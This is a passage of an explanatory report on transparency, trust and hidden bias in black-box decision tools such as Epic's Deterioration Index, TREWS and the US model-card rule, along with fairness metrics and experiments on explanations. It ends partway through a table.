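# Transparency, trust and hidden bias in black-box decision systems

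## What makes a decision system a black box, and what would make it transparent?

A black-box decision system is one whose users cannot follow how its model gets from input to output, because the model is too complex, because its owner keeps it secret, or both. Hospitals use such models to pick out patients who may be getting worse, universities to find students at risk of dropping out, and lenders and tax agencies to sort applications and returns. Many are monitoring tools, which score a continuing stream of cases and alert staff to those that may need action. Transparency, in the broad sense of making information about a system available, can affect whether an organisation adopts a tool even though it does not change the tool's predictions, and it is not clear why. It is also not clear whether explaining a model's outputs would expose a bias hidden inside it.

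The Deterioration Index, made by the US health-records company Epic Systems, is a typical monitoring tool. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the protocol for a study of the index at a 605-bed US hospital, lists the inputs as 31 physiological measures from the patient's record. The index gives each patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk that the patient will soon need intensive care or an emergency team, or will die.

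Hundreds of hospitals have adopted Epic's deterioration index since 2017. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) report in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* that Epic does not disclose how well the index works by race, ethnicity, age or sex, and that detailed demographics of its training data are not public. They studied the index at eight Midwestern hospitals while it ran in the background and no clinician acted on the scores. To catch half of the deteriorations, they had to set the alert threshold at 37.4, and at that setting only 2.1% of the high scores, or about one in 48, were right.

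### Secrecy, skill and complexity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity that each need a different remedy: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical skill among the people examining the system, and the complexity of learned models.

Companies keep models secret to protect a product, and public bodies often do so because they fear people will game the system. Veale (2017), in *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, interviewed 27 people who built or ran machine-learning projects for public bodies in five countries. One tax agency was willing to name the sectors where it modelled fraud but kept the model's weights private, in case publishing them made them less useful. Another withheld individual risk indicators even from its own auditors, who might otherwise investigate according to their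 idea of the model instead of its actual output. Veale notes that most of these worries were precautionary, not based on experience with a deployed system. Prison services in the UK and the Netherlands, however, publish the weights of their reoffending models.

Publishing the details of a decision system does little for a prisoner who doesn't know what logistic regression is. Reading code and statistics is a specialist skill, and people who lack it need training or an intermediary who can read for them.

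A model can be too complex to understand even when its owner discloses everything to an expert. A single decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and a patient reader can trace any case through it. A random forest combines the votes of hundreds of such trees, and a large neural network has millions of weights or more. An expert can inspect every tree or weight and still have no explanation of the model's behaviour that is simple enough for a person to hold in mind. Burrell argued that such models optimise over many dimensions at once, and that human reasoning does not work this way.

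By this standard, the Deterioration Index is an unusual black box because it is simple. It is a weighted sum of 31 inputs, so a statistician who had the weights could recompute any score. Its opacity seems to come mostly from secrecy and lack of skill. Hospitals can also use early warning scores of the NEWS family, which nurses can work out themselves from look-up tables that turn each vital sign into points, as Ghosh, Yang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Predicting deterioration in general ward using early deterioration indicator*. The current version, NEWS2, is standard across NHS England. However, *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that NEWS2 produces many false positives, so a readable score is not necessarily a good one.

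### Forms of transparency and who can use them

De Laat (2017) argued in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* that any call for transparency has to specify what the owner should disclose and to whom. The options range from a written description of the model to full access for an inspector, and a disclosure that suits a hospital manager may be useless to a patient.

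Documentation describes a model without revealing its internal workings. Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required makers of certified health-record software to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool, including who built and paid for it, what data it was trained on, how it performed in validation and what its known risks are. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these "model cards" to a nutrition label. Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to share the information with a limited set of identified users, not the public.

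The federal health-technology office removed the requirement in October 2026, along with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review of the rule by GAO, the congressional audit office. One of the health-technology office's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. But Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) notes that some public commenters had already replied that the real readers were the hospital teams responsible for governance, procurement and safety. Their reply is persuasive, because a committee can hardly decide whether to buy a tool without a description of its training data, even if a nurse on a night shift has little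 use for one.

Managers and regulators can also use published performance figures if they know how the publisher calculated them. The usual figure for a tool like the Deterioration Index is the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random case that deteriorated than to a random case that did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic first evaluated the index by hospital stay and reported an average of 0.801. In late 2022 it switched to evaluating each score separately and reported 0.710. Byrd and colleagues tried both methods at their own hospitals and got 0.685 by stay and 0.759 by score. All four figures are averages across a patient population, so a manager could not tell from them whether the tool worked badly for one group.

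An explanation of a single output is more useful to operators and to the people the system judges. It typically lists the inputs that pushed one score up or down. An explanation produced by a separate method after training is called post hoc, and its fidelity is how closely it matches what the model does. Clinicians do not want an explanation every time. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse saw less need for a complex explanation of a predicted bed move than of a pneumonia diagnosis that staff might confuse with another lung disease. Another thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior colleagues did. Explanations are valuable to the people being judged because they help them object. A tax analyst told Veale that transparency helped most when the agency had to explain a decision to a taxpayer or defend it before a tribunal.

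Some organisations build a model simple enough to read from the start. One contractor in Veale's interviews, who scored gang members for the risk of knife crime, started with 18,000 variables and cut them to 200, then 20, then 8. The contractor and the police had agreed beforehand on a target accuracy of around 75%. The final model was still a random forest, so staff could see which eight variables went in but could not easily trace how the model combined them.

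Access for auditors requires the least of operators and the public, because a specialist examines the system. An auditor may inspect the data and the model, run test cases, or compare decisions with what happened afterwards. Even records of decisions alone can be revealing. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps to decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the figure to 84%. These records show, without any inspection of the model, that reviewers overturned more than half of its non-approvals.

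De Laat weighed four objections to full public disclosure: sensitive personal data could leak, people could game the system, companies could lose their competitive edge, and the public would gain little insight from models that nobody can interpret. He concluded that only oversight bodies should have full transparency for now. The gaming objection looks weaker where a model uses facts that people cannot change, such as past convictions, which may be why prison services can publish theirs. The privacy objection applies to training data almost everywhere.

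### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's stated or felt confidence in a system. A system is trustworthy if it does its task well and fairly enough to deserve that confidence. Reliance is how often a person follows the system's output. It is appropriate when the person follows correct outputs and rejects wrong ones.

Suppose a hospital alert fires 100 times in a week and is right 70 times. Nurses rate their trust in it at 5 out of 10 and act on 60 of the alerts, 50 of them right and 10 wrong. The hospital then adds a panel listing three vital signs beside each alert, without changing the model. Trust rises to 8. In the next week, with the same mix of alerts, nurses act on 90, of which 65 are right and 25 wrong. The tool is as trustworthy as before, and the nurses are no better at telling right alerts from wrong ones. They handled 70 alerts appropriately in each week, following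 50 right ones and rejecting 20 wrong ones in the first, and following 65 right ones and rejecting 5 wrong ones in the second.

Interviews with clinicians suggest why trust in a system may not match its accuracy. In a study summarised in *Bridging the Gap*, a review of clinical decision tools, 17 nurses, doctors and other prescribers discussed a system for predicting deterioration. Their trust depended on how understandable and technically competent they thought it was, and those perceptions can change without any change in the error rate. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 45 of 57 clinicians reported that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust, and the same number were concerned about overreliance. 75% expressed some trust in AI for stable ward patients, compared with 44% for the critically ill. Both are small studies of attitudes,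 and what clinicians say in a survey is weak evidence of how often they follow wrong alerts.

### Three measures of bias

A system has hidden bias when it unjustifiably disadvantages a group and its users cannot see this from individual outputs. A nurse who finds that the alert missed a patient cannot tell whether it misses such patients more often in one group than in another without comparing the rates. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, collect the standard definitions. In the formulas below, A is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which law or policy forbids unequal treatment, and a and b are two groups. Ŷ = 1 means that the tool flags the patient, and Y = 1 means that the patient actually deteriorates.

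Two hypothetical tools are each applied to 1,000 patients from group A, of whom 100 deteriorate, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 200 deteriorate.

| | Tool 1, group a | Tool 1, group b | Tool 2, group a | Tool 2, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 170 | 240 | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged and deteriorated | 80 | 160 | 90 | 120 |
| Selection rate | 17% | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| Deteriorating patients missed | 20% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
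| Stable patients flagged | 10% | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| Flags that were right | 47% | 67% | 45% | 60% |

The gap in selection rates is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

For Tool 1 it is 17% − 24%, or −7 percentage points. For Tool 2 it is zero, a condition known as statistical parity.

The gap in error rates compares mistakes among people whose true outcome was the same. For missed cases it is

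P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) − P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b).

Here Tool 1 has no gap, while Tool 2 misses 40% of the group b patients who need help, which gives it a gap of 10% − 40%, or −30 points. "Equal opportunity" requires this gap to be zero, and "equalized odds" also requires a zero gap in false alarm rates.

Each tool passes the test that the other fails, which reflects a general limit. When groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration (a score of 30 meaning a 30% risk in every group) cannot all hold at once. Popoola and Sheppard trace this result to several earlier proofs. Someone therefore has to choose which criteria to prioritize, and the choice depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. Missed cases matter most on a hospital ward, where flagged patients get help, while false alarms deserve more weight in fraud detection,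 where flagged people are investigated.

Both measures are outcome tests, which need only decisions and results, not access to the model's workings. Any gap they find still needs interpreting. Byrd and colleagues found that the Deterioration Index caught deteriorating American Indian or Alaska Native patients at 0.64 times the rate for White patients, and Black patients at 1.21 times that rate. The low figure is based on only 33 hospital stays in which a patient deteriorated. It may also reflect the hospitals more than the model. The study counted transfer to intensive care as deterioration, and if staff transferred White patients sooner at the same level of illness, an unbiased model would appear to underestimate the risk for everyone else.

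The remaining measure concerns one person at a time. Write f(x, a) for the model's output when the protected attribute is a and all other inputs are x. The measure is

f(x, a) − f(x, b).

A paired test compares a system's outputs for two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute or in a signal of it. Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 60 or more, and the same application scores 63 with the sex recorded as male and 57 with it recorded as female. The 6-point difference reverses the decision. If the lender runs 1,000 applications both ways and 40 decisions change, the flip rate is 4%.

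### Direct use and proxies

A model uses an attribute directly when the attribute is one of its inputs and affects the output. A paired test that changes only that input can detect this. Deleting the input leaves the test with nothing to change, so it will detect no bias. But the model may still be biased through a proxy, which is another input that carries information about the attribute.

A lender's model might have no field for ethnicity but reject everyone from the north side of a city and approve everyone else. If 800 of 1,000 applicants in group b live there, and 200 of 1,000 in group a, the approval rates are 20% and 80%, a gap of 60 percentage points. Yet changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity would never change a decision. De Laat cites redlining, a real practice of this kind in which lenders excluded whole neighbourhoods. Counterfactual fairness, a stricter version of the paired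 comparison, is meant to catch such cases. It requires the output to stay the same when the attribute changes together with everything it would have caused to change, possibly including the address. To apply it, an auditor needs a causal model of these connections, which people can reasonably dispute.

A lender could go further and delete every input that correlates with ethnicity. De Laat objects that each deletion also removes information that helps to predict repayment, and that it is hard to separate the discriminatory part of a variable from the rest. The police contractor in Veale's interviews built one model with the sensitive variables and one without, showed the client how much predictive power they added, and let the client decide whether to use them. This comparison does not show how much of the same information the remaining inputs still carry.

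## Why does transparency affect adoption if it leaves predictions unchanged?

A prediction of deterioration helps a patient only if somebody acts on it. A hospital committee decides whether to buy a prediction tool and turn it on, and then nurses and doctors decide whether to respond to each alert. Transparency can influence both decisions without changing the model. A committee that knows how two products performed on patients like its own can choose the better one, and a nurse who can see what triggered an alert may go to the patient sooner or dismiss a faulty reading faster.

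A post hoc explanation cannot make a model more accurate, because the model has already produced its output. An explanation method might take a patient's record and the model that scored it, and list the three inputs that raised the score most. That list isn't fed back into the model, so a hospital that hides it from staff gets the same scores as one that displays it. Publishing a model card or a validation study doesn't change the scores either. A developer may read an explanation, notice that the model relies on a miscoded blood test, and retrain the model, but the gain in accuracy then comes from the retraining.

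Measured accuracy can still change once staff act on the predictions. If a nurse responds to a correct alert and the patient recovers, the record contains an alert with no deterioration after it, which looks like a false alarm. Byrd and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of the Deterioration Index because no clinician was acting on the scores at the time.

### One set of alerts, three results

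In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, and a tool flags 80 of them plus 90 patients who stay stable. If staff act on a share p of the correct alerts and a share q of the wrong ones, they reach 80p deteriorating patients and make 90q needless responses.

| How staff respond | Alerts acted on | Deteriorating patients reached | Needless responses | Responses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
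| They follow 30% of all alerts | 51 | 24 | 27 | 47% |
| They follow 60% of all alerts | 102 | 48 | 54 | 47% |
| They follow 70% of correct alerts and 30% of wrong ones | 83 | 56 | 27 | 67% |

The model is the same each time. It catches 80% of deteriorations, and 47% of its alerts are right.

When staff double the share of alerts they follow, from 30% to 60%, they reach 24 more deteriorating patients and make 27 more needless responses. If reaching a deteriorating patient brings a benefit b and a needless response does harm c, this is an improvement when 24b is greater than 27c, or when b is more than about 1.13 times c. A hospital ward will usually meet this condition easily, since a needless response may take ten minutes of a nurse's time and a missed patient may die. A benefits agency might not, if each needless response is a fraud investigation of an honest claimant. Greater adoption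 of an unchanged tool can therefore do harm.

Staff who follow 70% of correct alerts and 30% of wrong ones reach eight more deteriorating patients, with half as many needless responses, than staff who follow 60% of all alerts. An explanation could help staff tell correct alerts from wrong ones if it gave them something to check. If the panel beside an alert lists a heart rate of 180, and the nurse finds a loose sensor and a comfortable patient, the nurse can reject the alert. The final decision is then correct even though the model's prediction was wrong. Controlled experiments can test whether real explanations have this effect by holding the model fixed and varying only the explanation.

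However staff respond, the alerts can lead them to at most 80 of the 100 deteriorating patients, because the other 20 never trigger an alert. To reach those 20 through the tool, the hospital needs a different model or a lower alert threshold, and a lower threshold will bring more false alarms.

### Would a readable model be less accurate?

Replacing a black box with a model people can read does change the predictions, and many developers assume it makes them worse. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputed this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that complex methods often do no better than simple ones when the data are well prepared and consist of meaningful variables, such as age, blood pressure or number of past offences.

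One of Rudin's examples was COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, which may draw on more than 130 factors. She compared it with a short list of rules that an algorithm had learned from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant could check them in a minute.

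Rudin also gave a general reason to expect such results. Any dataset is finite, so many different models fit it almost equally well. If that set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes at least one simple enough to read. She added that readable models can become more accurate over the course of a project, because analysts who can see what a model is doing find errors in the data and fix them in the next version.

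The reply is that "often" depends on the problem. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treated a demand for readability as a restriction on which models a developer may choose from. Statistical learning theory splits the error of a learned model into two parts:

error = lowest error of any model in the permitted set + extra error from learning on limited data.

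Restricting the choice to readable models cannot lower the error of the best available model, but it can lower the error added by choosing a model from limited data, because a smaller set of candidates is less able to fit noise. If this reduction is larger than the accuracy lost through the restriction, the readable model predicts better. A hospital with records of a few thousand patients may therefore lose no accuracy by requiring a simple score, while a developer with millions of scans may lose a lot. Rudin acknowledged that images are a harder case, though she and others have built image classifiers that justify each decision by comparing parts of a picture with parts of known examples. She also acknowledged that readable models can take more computation and expert effort to build.

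Most of Rudin's case still holds for monitoring tools despite this reply, because most of these tools run on tables of vital signs, laboratory results and past events. But somebody has to test the claim for each tool. Rudin suggested requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives were on the same task. That seems a modest request, as a developer can fit a logistic regression to a prepared table in an afternoon, and any small loss of accuracy would then be measured instead of assumed. Epic could make the Deterioration Index readable with no loss of accuracy by publishing the weights, since every score would stay the same.

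A hospital might reasonably accept a small loss in performance if staff used the readable model more. In the invented example, suppose the black box flags 80 of the 100 deteriorating patients and a readable replacement flags 70. If staff follow 30% of the black box's alerts, they reach 24 of those patients. They would need to follow only 35% of the replacement's alerts to do as well, and at 60% they would reach 42. This argument depends on readability increasing use, which the evidence from hospitals only weakly supports.

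### What hospital staff used, and what they asked for

The National Early Warning Score is highly transparent because a nurse can calculate it by hand. *Minimal Impact of Implemented Early Warning Score and Best Practice Alert for Patient Deterioration* (Bedoya et al., 2019) studied what happened when an academic hospital and a community hospital added the score to their electronic records with an automatic alert. It compared 42,402 patients from the year before the change with 42,920 from a year after it. The alert fired 175,357 times. Only 2.2% of alerts at the academic hospital and 7.4% at the community hospital were followed within 12 hours by the patient needing intensive care or dying. Nurses generally ignored the alerts, and the rate of intensive care transfer or death did not change. Staff could see how each score was calculated, but that gave them no reason to respond to alerts that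 were nearly always wrong.

Sepsis Watch is a deep learning tool from a project that began in 2016 at Duke University's health system. Its developers deliberately put little weight on explaining its scores. Sepsis is a dangerous inflammatory response to infection. About one in five patients admitted to Duke developed it, and about one in ten of those died during their stay. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tool worked in the emergency department. The model scored each patient from the electronic record, and high-risk patients appeared as cards on an iPad. The nurse responsible for the iPad phoned the patient's doctor and reported the risk category. If the doctor agreed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracked the case until the treatment was complete.

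The developers of Sepsis Watch doubted that they could meaningfully explain a sepsis score. Clinicians have no agreed definition of sepsis, experts reviewing the same cases often disagree on the diagnosis, and researchers do not fully understand why the condition develops. The developers also noted that doctors rely every day on laboratory tests whose workings they could not describe. A doctor knows how often a blood test misses a disease or raises a false alarm, and trusts regulators to keep the laboratory reliable. Sendak and colleagues tried to earn similar trust for Sepsis Watch through rigorous documentation, validation on the hospital's own patients, and long contact with the people who would use it.

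This comparison is persuasive about doctors at the bedside, but it also shows that a model without an explanation needs published error rates and an outside body to check them. Blood tests have these, but most predictive tools don't unless a hospital does the work itself, as Duke did.

The evidence on Sepsis Watch comes from the project team's experience over two and a half years, along with 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an independently funded anthropologist. It is good evidence of how one hospital brought an opaque tool into routine care, but much weaker evidence of what caused staff to accept it, because the people who built the tool were also assessing it and no other ward received the same model with explanations added. The dedicated nurse may have mattered more than any document, since a doctor who got a phone call from a colleague could ask questions about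 the patient, which a score on a screen does not allow.

The best data on use come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), another machine-learning tool for sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) presents two years of figures from five US hospitals. The system screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. Most earlier systems either had reported response rates of 6% to 45% or needed dedicated staff to handle alerts.

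Clinicians evaluated about 28,000 alerts but confirmed sepsis in 38% of them, fewer than 11,000. The 89% figure shows that staff paid attention to the tool, but not how well they separated correct alerts from wrong ones. Measuring that would require an independent judgement of which patients had sepsis.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals, a non-teaching hospital in the north-eastern United States, in 2018 and 2019 to find out why staff used the system. None of them fully understood the model. Some believed that it checked whether vital signs had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert did, but it had learned combinations of risk factors from five years of patient data. The interviewees still used it, and they did not think that knowing the reasoning behind an individual alert would change their decisions. The system offered measures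 of how much each input had mattered, but clinicians had little time to explore them.

Staff were more interested in whether the tool worked. They had watched it on their own patients and learned when it tended to be right. Many used it because a colleague or head of department had recommended it, or because they had read about how its makers developed and validated it. One emergency doctor wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build the model and which to test it, and whether those patients resembled the doctor's own. Staff also valued training sessions where they could question design choices, and being able to adjust the display and the alert's sensitivity.

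All 20 preferred TREWS to the alert it had replaced, which kept firing for the same patient after a doctor had ruled out sepsis. After feedback from clinicians, the developers had also programmed TREWS to wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so that a doctor who went to the bedside would find something to confirm. The delay probably helped staff to trust the tool, but unlike an explanation, it changed what the tool did. An earlier warning might have been more useful to a patient if the doctor had been willing to believe it.

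*Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (2022), a companion study of the five hospitals, examined which clinicians responded to alerts. Emergency department staff and clinicians who had dealt with an alert before were more likely to interact with one. Clinicians also paid more attention to alerts about sicker patients. The link with past experience fits what the interviewees said about learning to trust the tool by using it, but the same link would also appear if some clinicians liked alerts more than others and so responded to both early and later ones.

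Staff were much less impressed by Early Warning System 2.0, a machine-learning sepsis alert at a teaching hospital in Philadelphia. Ginestra and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning–Based Early Warning System*, surveyed nurses and prescribing clinicians in November and December 2016, five months after the hospital switched the alert on. It fired 362 times during the six-week study. Nurses answered the first survey, within six hours of an alert, in 50% of cases, and prescribers in 30%. Of those who answered, 42% of nurses and 16% of prescribers found the alert helpful. Only 24% of nurses and 13% of prescribers found anything new about the patient after responding to it, and most said it had not changed their view of the patient's risk.

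The answers suggest a simpler explanation for this reception than opacity. In most cases, the alert was about a patient whose condition the staff already knew, or whom they did not believe to be septic. A list of contributing inputs might have persuaded some of the doubters, but it could hardly have helped a doctor who had already started treatment. Because response rates were low, we don't know what the other clinicians thought, and people with a complaint may have been more willing to fill in the form.

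In the survey described earlier, most clinicians said that understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust. Yet the TREWS interviewees, who were using a working tool, made little use of its explanations and cared more about validation, experience and fit with their work. A likely reason is that survey respondents are judging an imagined tool, and without experience of it they have little to go on except an account of how it works. If so, explanations may matter most in the first weeks of a deployment and less as staff learn how often the tool is right. None of these studies followed clinicians from the first alert onwards in a way that could test this.

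None of the hospitals randomised transparency either. When the TREWS hospital replaced its old alert, staff got better precision, fewer repeated warnings, training, a say in the design and some information about the model at about the same time. Their response might be due to any of these. Comparisons between hospitals have a similar problem, since Duke assigned a nurse to its alerts and the Philadelphia hospital surveyed busy clinicians about theirs. A direct test would send identical alerts to two groups of wards, show an explanation in only one group, and count how many correct and how many wrong alerts each group followed. Without such a test, the hospital evidence supports only the conclusion that clinicians can adopt a model they do not understand if they have other grounds for thinking it reliable.

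Most of those other grounds are also forms of transparency. A validation study, a description of the training population and a meeting with the developers all provide information about the system, though none of them shows how the model reached a particular score. They have their effect mostly before an alert appears. Henry and colleagues concluded that many of the strongest influences on trust operate outside the moment when a clinician evaluates an alert. Sendak and colleagues note that hospital leaders decide whether to adopt a technology at all, with oversight from regulators and compliance staff. For example, hundreds of hospitals installed the Deterioration Index although its maker disclosed little about it, perhaps because it came from the company that already supplied their records system.

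### The US model-card requirement

In January 2025, the US government began requiring makers of certified health-record software to supply documentation of the 31 source attributes for each predictive tool. The federal health-technology office expected hospitals to use this information to compare tools and pick more accurate ones. It estimated that this would save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis detection alone, according to its later account in the Federal Register (2025).

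Choosing better models can raise the quality of care even though no individual model improves. Suppose 100 hospitals of equal size each buy one of two sepsis tools. One tool catches 80% of cases and the other 60%, but the sales material doesn't show which is better. If half of the hospitals buy each, the tools catch 70% of cases on average. If every hospital can read a trustworthy card and buys the better tool, the average is 80%. (These figures are also invented.) For this to work, the cards must be accurate, hospitals must be free to switch, and somebody at each hospital must read the card before signing the contract.

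The office proposed to abolish the requirement on 29 December 2025, when the cards were less than a year old. In its Federal Register notice, it explained that software developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the attributes during care. It also said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or modified an attribute, or that the cards had led a hospital to remove a deficient algorithm or test an algorithm on local data. The office concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals and clinicians would find the information valuable.

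The other reasons concerned the burden on industry and the direction of federal policy. Developers complained that the requirements held back innovation and that other technology companies selling similar tools did not face such strict rules. The office accepted that it had no authority to cover all of those companies. President Trump had also revoked the executive orders on AI safety and racial equity that the office cited when it adopted the requirement, and a new order required agencies to review rules connected with the old AI policy.

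The most important of these reasons is the lack of evidence that anyone used the cards, but it is weaker than it sounds. The statement about clinicians' lack of time came from an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, a trade group of the companies subject to the rule, when the cards had been available for less than four months. The office was right that it lacked public evidence of use, but there is little reason to expect any, because a procurement committee that reads a card and rejects a product does not normally publish the fact. Hospitals also replace software slowly, so many may not have had a relevant purchase to make in 2025. The office could have surveyed hospitals or asked them for records of their reviews, but the notice does not mention any such study. Still, supporters of the cards had no evidence of benefit from that first year, and the office had promised benefits in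 the billions.

In its final rule of October 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC presented its deregulation as a way to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. It argued that lower barriers to certification would increase competition and give hospitals more products to choose from. Removing the cards fits poorly with that aim, because more products are of limited use to a hospital that has less information for choosing between them.

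Besides clinicians' neglect of the cards, the final rule gave two specific reasons for dropping them, according to Nonalgorithmic: the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of commenters on the proposal had opposed the removal, some arguing that the cards' real readers were hospital governance teams.

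The hospital studies support that objection. The emergency doctor in the TREWS interviews wanted to know who was in the development and validation data, which is the sort of fact the cards contained, to decide whether to rely on the tool at all. Nobody needs to look that up again for each patient, so how often clinicians open a card during care is a poor measure of its value. The office's stronger point was that it had seen no use by administrators either, but both sides lack data on that.

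Many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which weakens the argument that other regulators can take over. Nonalgorithmic notes that only the nondiscrimination rule remains for these tools. To comply with that rule, a hospital needs to know how a tool performs for different groups, and it will now have to obtain that information itself.

The savings are also hard to attribute. Pennic reports that the government expects the rule to save $1.55 billion in present value, or about $108 million a year. That figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 certification criteria and revises seven others, including the one that contained the model cards. Without a separate figure for what the cards cost developers, nobody can compare that cost with the value of choosing better tools.

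After the change takes effect on 28 December 2026, a hospital can still ask for the same facts. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements, to demand them again with every model update, and to keep their own records of the alerts that staff override. Developers will also no longer have a duty to manage risks, so hospitals will have to watch for declining performance themselves. A large teaching hospital with its own data scientists can probably do all this. A small hospital that takes whichever tools come with its records system has less bargaining power and fewer people to run the checks. It may also need the checks more, if its patients differ from those in the training data.

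## Do explanations make people trust and use a system more?

Experiments can isolate the effect of an explanation, which the hospital studies could not do. Research so far suggests that explanations raise stated trust slightly on average. Their effect on reliance is less consistent, and in some experiments people followed a model less when they could see how it worked.

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024. They found an average correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218) between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4% of the variation in trust is associated with explainability.

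If all 90 studies had compared people who saw an explanation with an equal number who did not, a correlation of 0.196 would mean that average trust was about 0.4 standard deviations higher among those who saw one. A random person who saw an explanation would report more trust than a random person who did not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference.

The narrow interval describes the average across studies, and the result at a particular hospital or bank may well fall outside it. Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of the variation in the studies' results to real differences between the studies and the rest to chance. Given their estimate of the size of those differences, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to almost 0.4.

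The average also probably does not measure an effect of explanations. The studies range from work on data governance to work on interface design, and Atf and Lewis give no separate result for randomised experiments. Sixty of the studies measured trust with questionnaires. If a questionnaire asks the same people how understandable a system is and how much they trust it, those who like the system may rate it highly on both, which would produce a correlation even if the explanations did not change anyone's trust. The other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, which do not normally yield a correlation. The paper also reports its main result inconsistently. It later gives the figure as 0.194, and it calls the link "weak" in some places and "moderate" in others. By the paper's own scale, the link is weak (0.1 to 0.3).

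### A readable model that staff overruled

A field experiment at a fashion company found that employees preferred a model they could not interpret to one they could when deciding how many units of each product to send to each store (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May ... Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*). Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, the group behind Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman.

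For half of the decisions, employees received a recommendation from a readable model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. If a store had sold 10, 14 and 12 handbags in those weeks, and the weights were 20%, 30% and 50%, the average would be

0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.5 × 12 = 12.2 handbags.

(The numbers are invented.) For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays. Employees could not trace how the model reached a number.

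The two models performed similarly. But when employees felt very uncertain about what would sell, they accepted more of the unreadable model's recommendations, and their decisions turned out better. To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 people (ten decision makers, two managers and two of the developers).

They called the first reason overconfident troubleshooting. When the readable model recommended something surprising, employees looked for the cause. They could see what went into the average, so they made up a story about why the model had gone wrong and overruled it. Employees understood the model less well than they believed. Brown reports that when employees overruled the model, stores ran out of stock more often and sold less. Employees could not question the machine-learning model in the same way, so they had less to object to.

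The second reason was the involvement of respected peers, which DeStefano and colleagues called social proofing. Employees knew that peers with the same experience had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model. People who are unsure what to do often follow others they think are better informed, and these employees seem to have treated their peers' involvement as a reason to accept advice they could not check.

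The experiment cannot separate these two reasons. The researchers attributed the result to the combination of an unreadable model and peers who had worked on it, and nobody tested a readable model that respected colleagues had helped build. The models also had different inputs. An employee who knew a promotion was coming had a sensible reason to distrust an average of past sales, even if overruling it led to worse results overall. So the result shows that readability is not enough to win acceptance, but it is weaker evidence that readability itself put employees off.

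*The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using one algorithm throughout. Its 609 participants ran an imaginary bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order before knowing the demand. In each of 30 rounds, most participants chose a number, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept their own number or switched. The groups differed in what they learned about the algorithm.

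| What participants saw with the recommendation | Recommendations followed | Stated trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| General information about AI only (black box) | 45.2% | 4.09 |
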